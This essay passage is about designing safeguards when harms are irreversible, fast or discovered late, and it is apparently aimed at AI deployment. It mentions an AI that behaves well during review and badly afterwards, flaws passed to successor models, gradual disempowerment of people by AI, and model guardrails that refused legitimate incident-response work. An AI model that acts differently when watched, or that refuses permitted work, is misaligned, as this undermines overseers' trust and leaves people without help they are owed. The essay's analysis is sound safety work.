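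Holding an action for approval can still prevent these harms if the reviewer sees exactly what will go out. A reviewer with a list of everything in the Claude Code update might have noticed an unexpected 59.8-megabyte file. But reviewers miss things, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, notes that Anthropic had accidentally revealed an unreleased model only days earlier. It is safer to keep secrets from any agent that doesn't need them, and not to publish weights that would be dangerous without their guardrails.

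### Six seconds to stop a missile

On 30 January 2024, a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces came within about a mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. The gun is computer-controlled, according to Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. American destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. If such a missile flies at 600 miles an hour, a crew has 48 seconds before impact at eight miles and six seconds at one mile. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a defence official declined to explain why the crew had used the gun instead of longer-range weapons.

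Better radar and longer-range interceptors can give a crew more time early in an attack, but they don't help once a missile has got past them. People therefore have to limit beforehand where and for how long the gun may fire by itself.

The time limit alone can make a large difference. Suppose friendly aircraft stray into the gun's zone at random, once every five hours on average. If the captain switches the gun to automatic for ten minutes, there is about a 3% chance that one will enter, compared with above 99% over a whole day. The captain can spend an hour discussing with other officers whether to switch the gun to automatic, but nobody has time for that once a missile is a mile away.

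But limits set in advance cover only what people foresaw. A damaged friendly aircraft flying low and fast towards the ship might look enough like a missile for the gun to fire, and nobody would have time to stop it. Software that must cut off an intruder within seconds has the same problem, but its designers can often choose a response that is easy to reverse, such as blocking a connection.

### Flaws that come to light too late

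In March 2012, the developers of OpenSSL, a free program that encrypted much of the web's traffic, released a version with a small mistake. The mistake let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys, and a second programmer had missed it when reviewing the change. Researchers made the flaw public, under the name Heartbleed, in April 2014. An update fixed the flaw, but server owners usually couldn't tell whether anyone had already taken their keys. A six-month window for undoing the release would have closed more than a year and a half before the flaw became public.

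An AI agent that writes code can leave a similar flaw. Waghmare and Sufi argue that a restoration must protect later work. After two years, that work may make up most of the system.

A flaw in an AI model could spread to its successors, because developers use current models to write training code and produce training examples for the next ones. Suppose a flaw takes a year on average to be found, and the developer starts a new generation every four months. The formula used for undo windows gives a 72% chance that the flaw is still hidden when the next generation starts, and a 37% chance when the third one starts. A developer who found the flaw that late would have to throw away several generations of work or try to remove a flaw that may have changed along the way.

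*You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) describes another way for harm to appear late. A model that resists misuse today may be easy to manipulate with the methods of 2035, while some of its abilities, especially in biology, will be just as dangerous. The post is speculation, apart from Mcmurchie's experience that old models are easy to manipulate. Still, a developer can't repair copies of published weights on other people's computers, though it can retire a model from its own servers.

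Lengthening the undo window is an inefficient way to deal with such flaws. Developers can look for them earlier by having a separate team or an unrelated model test the work. They can also record which model produced which code and data so that they know what to replace. Testing won't find a flaw that nobody thinks to look for. If a hidden flaw could be catastrophic, the developer should limit the system's power so that it can't cause a catastrophe, or not deploy it.

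A capable system may also behave well while people are reviewing it and badly afterwards, so even a long review that finds no problems can't replace limits on what the system can do.

### Small steps that nobody can afford to reverse

Suppose a company replaces its 20 invoice clerks with AI agents, one a month. Reversing the first replacement might cost $10,000, because the remaining clerks can train a new colleague. Once the last clerk has left, nobody at the company knows the job, and rebuilding the department might cost $1 million and take six months. Yet the manager who approves the last replacement sees about the same saving as for the first. Zhai and colleagues class an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would cost too much, so by their definition 20 reversible steps have added up to an irreversible change.

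*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen to a whole society. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, governments could live on taxes from AI profits and might become like oil states, which depend little on their citizens' taxes and can ignore their wishes. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't, and people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make it harder to go back.

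Repairing one part of the system can also weaken another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on it more and have less influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues fear an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the companies and receive the profits, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Unless the AI was misaligned, the likely result would then be that a few people held great power, not that nobody had control. The essay also argues that people would have time to understand a gradual problem and respond to it with AI's help, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises such scenarios for including only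 the feedback that makes matters worse. He expects organised opposition and social conflict, which could slow or reverse the trend.

The point about ownership is a good answer to the claim that everyone would lose control, but people who own almost nothing would lose their influence either way. The argument that people can respond later is weaker, because reversal gets harder with every step, as it did for the company. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but they don't guarantee that it would come while reversal was still practical. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the change, for example by tracking AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Without such figures, it is hard to know how far the process has gone.

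The company could set a limit on the total before it starts, such as always keeping five clerks who do real work. At $60,000 each, they would cost $300,000 a year. If their only benefit is avoiding a $1 million rebuild, they are worth the money only when the company expects to need one at least every three years or so, so most companies would probably let the clerks go. A hospital or a tax office might cause far more harm to other people if its agents failed, which is a reason for the law to require a reserve of trained staff there. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

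### How a safety margin turns into extra speed

In March 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) traces the accident to people in different departments and companies who made separate decisions about the ship's load, passengers, timetable and docking. Each was trying to work cheaply or quickly and could not see how much of the safety margin the others had used.

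Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought organisations under commercial pressure tend to drift towards such accidents. Managers push for lower costs, workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both keep trying small variations. Over time, ordinary practice moves towards the limit of what is safe. Several layers of protection can hide this drift, because when one layer fails, the others hold and nothing visible happens. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. Because the simulation was based on his theory, it shows that the theory is consistent but doesn't show that real organisations follow it.

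A wider margin doesn't necessarily make a system safer. Rasmussen cited research in which drivers adapted to anti-lock brakes in ways that offset the safety benefit. He expected people to respond similarly to other added margins, and warned that a redesign could make a system less safe if it left less room to recover from a mistake.

The online shop could lose its safety margin without anyone deciding to give it up. At 40 orders a minute, an engineer has five hours to respond before the order queue fills. If sales grow to 160 a minute, the queue fills in 75 minutes. A manager might also notice that nobody has ever needed the five hours and stop paying for an engineer at night. An AI developer with a reliable emergency stop could likewise use it as a reason to start more training runs with fewer people watching, especially if a competitor is close behind.

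Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to make the limits of safe operation visible and let people practise working near them. He thought this could be safer than a large margin that erodes unpredictably. He also thought safety campaigns help, but only while someone keeps up the pressure.

The shop could display the queue as minutes remaining instead of the number of orders, and have software restrict the agent to routine repairs when fewer than 180 minutes remain. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales should have to approve any lower limit. The shop should also pause the agent without warning a few times a year and measure how long the engineer takes to understand what it was doing. If she needs two hours and the queue lasts 75 minutes, the shop no longer has enough margin to wait for her. Managers can cancel these drills too, but a cancelled drill is easier to notice than a slowly shrinking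 margin.

Using part of a margin for speed isn't always a mistake, since faster repairs and better services also help people.

### Waiting has victims too

In cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% with every minute before an electric shock restores a normal rhythm. An implanted defibrillator detects the problem and gives the shock within seconds, without waiting for anyone's approval. If a doctor had to approve each shock after a ten-minute review, most of the patients would die. Doctors instead use their judgement beforehand, when they program the device.

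Precautions against misuse can also delay the people they are meant to protect. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff couldn't use the leading commercial models to investigate, because the models' guardrails could not distinguish an "incident responder from an attacker". Lex reports that the staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. Publishing weights may be irreversible, but here it helped the company investigate an attack.

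Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the objection furthest. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might cure their diseases and even reverse ageing. Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about the dangers of AI, compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If success kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building such AI at once then raises life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

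(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, it would still hold for any x below 33%.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the danger. In a simplified version of his model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting. Suppose the danger, x, starts at 20% and research reduces it by a fifth each year. The best choice is then to wait about three years, until x is about 10%. If research reduces x by only a twentieth each year, it is better to go ahead at once, because too many people would die while the danger slowly fell.

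These results depend heavily on what the model counts. Bostrom considers only people who are alive now, so he does not count the loss of all future generations as part of the harm of extinction. To get the 97% figure, he also treats a small chance of an extremely long life as better than a normal life. Many patients would not accept that, although he tests other versions in which additional years are worth less. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

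But even under Bostrom's assumptions, a short review can be justified. Each person has about a 0.1% chance of dying during a two-week pause, so the pause is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Bostrom often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

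Anyone deciding whether to delay an action should count the harm to the people it would have helped. Reviewers can easily overlook them, because a patient who dies before a treatment arrives seldom appears in an accident report. Giving every pause an end date and a specific question to answer would help, as would letting the parts of a project already known to be safe go ahead.

### Matching the safeguard to the failure

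| Failure | Design it defeats | Safeguard needed instead |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is final at once, as with leaked code or a death | Undo, or a halt after the event | Prevention: keep secrets out of reach, check before release, or don't publish |
| The decision window is only seconds long, as with a missile a mile away | Holding an action for approval | Limits set beforehand on where, when and for how long the system may act |
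| A flaw comes to light late, as with Heartbleed | Undo windows and short trial releases | Independent tests and records of later work; narrow permissions or no deployment if the flaw could be catastrophic |
| Reversible steps add up to dependence | Undo, or approval of one step at a time | A limit on the total, and trained people who still do the work |
| The system behaves well only during review | A longer review | Permissions too narrow for bad behaviour to do serious harm |
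| The organisation spends its safety margin on speed | Reserves, queues and safe states | A visible minimum, surprise drills, and an independent person who must approve any reduction |
| Waiting hurts people whom the action would have helped | Holding every action by default | Immediate action within preset limits, and an end date for every pause |
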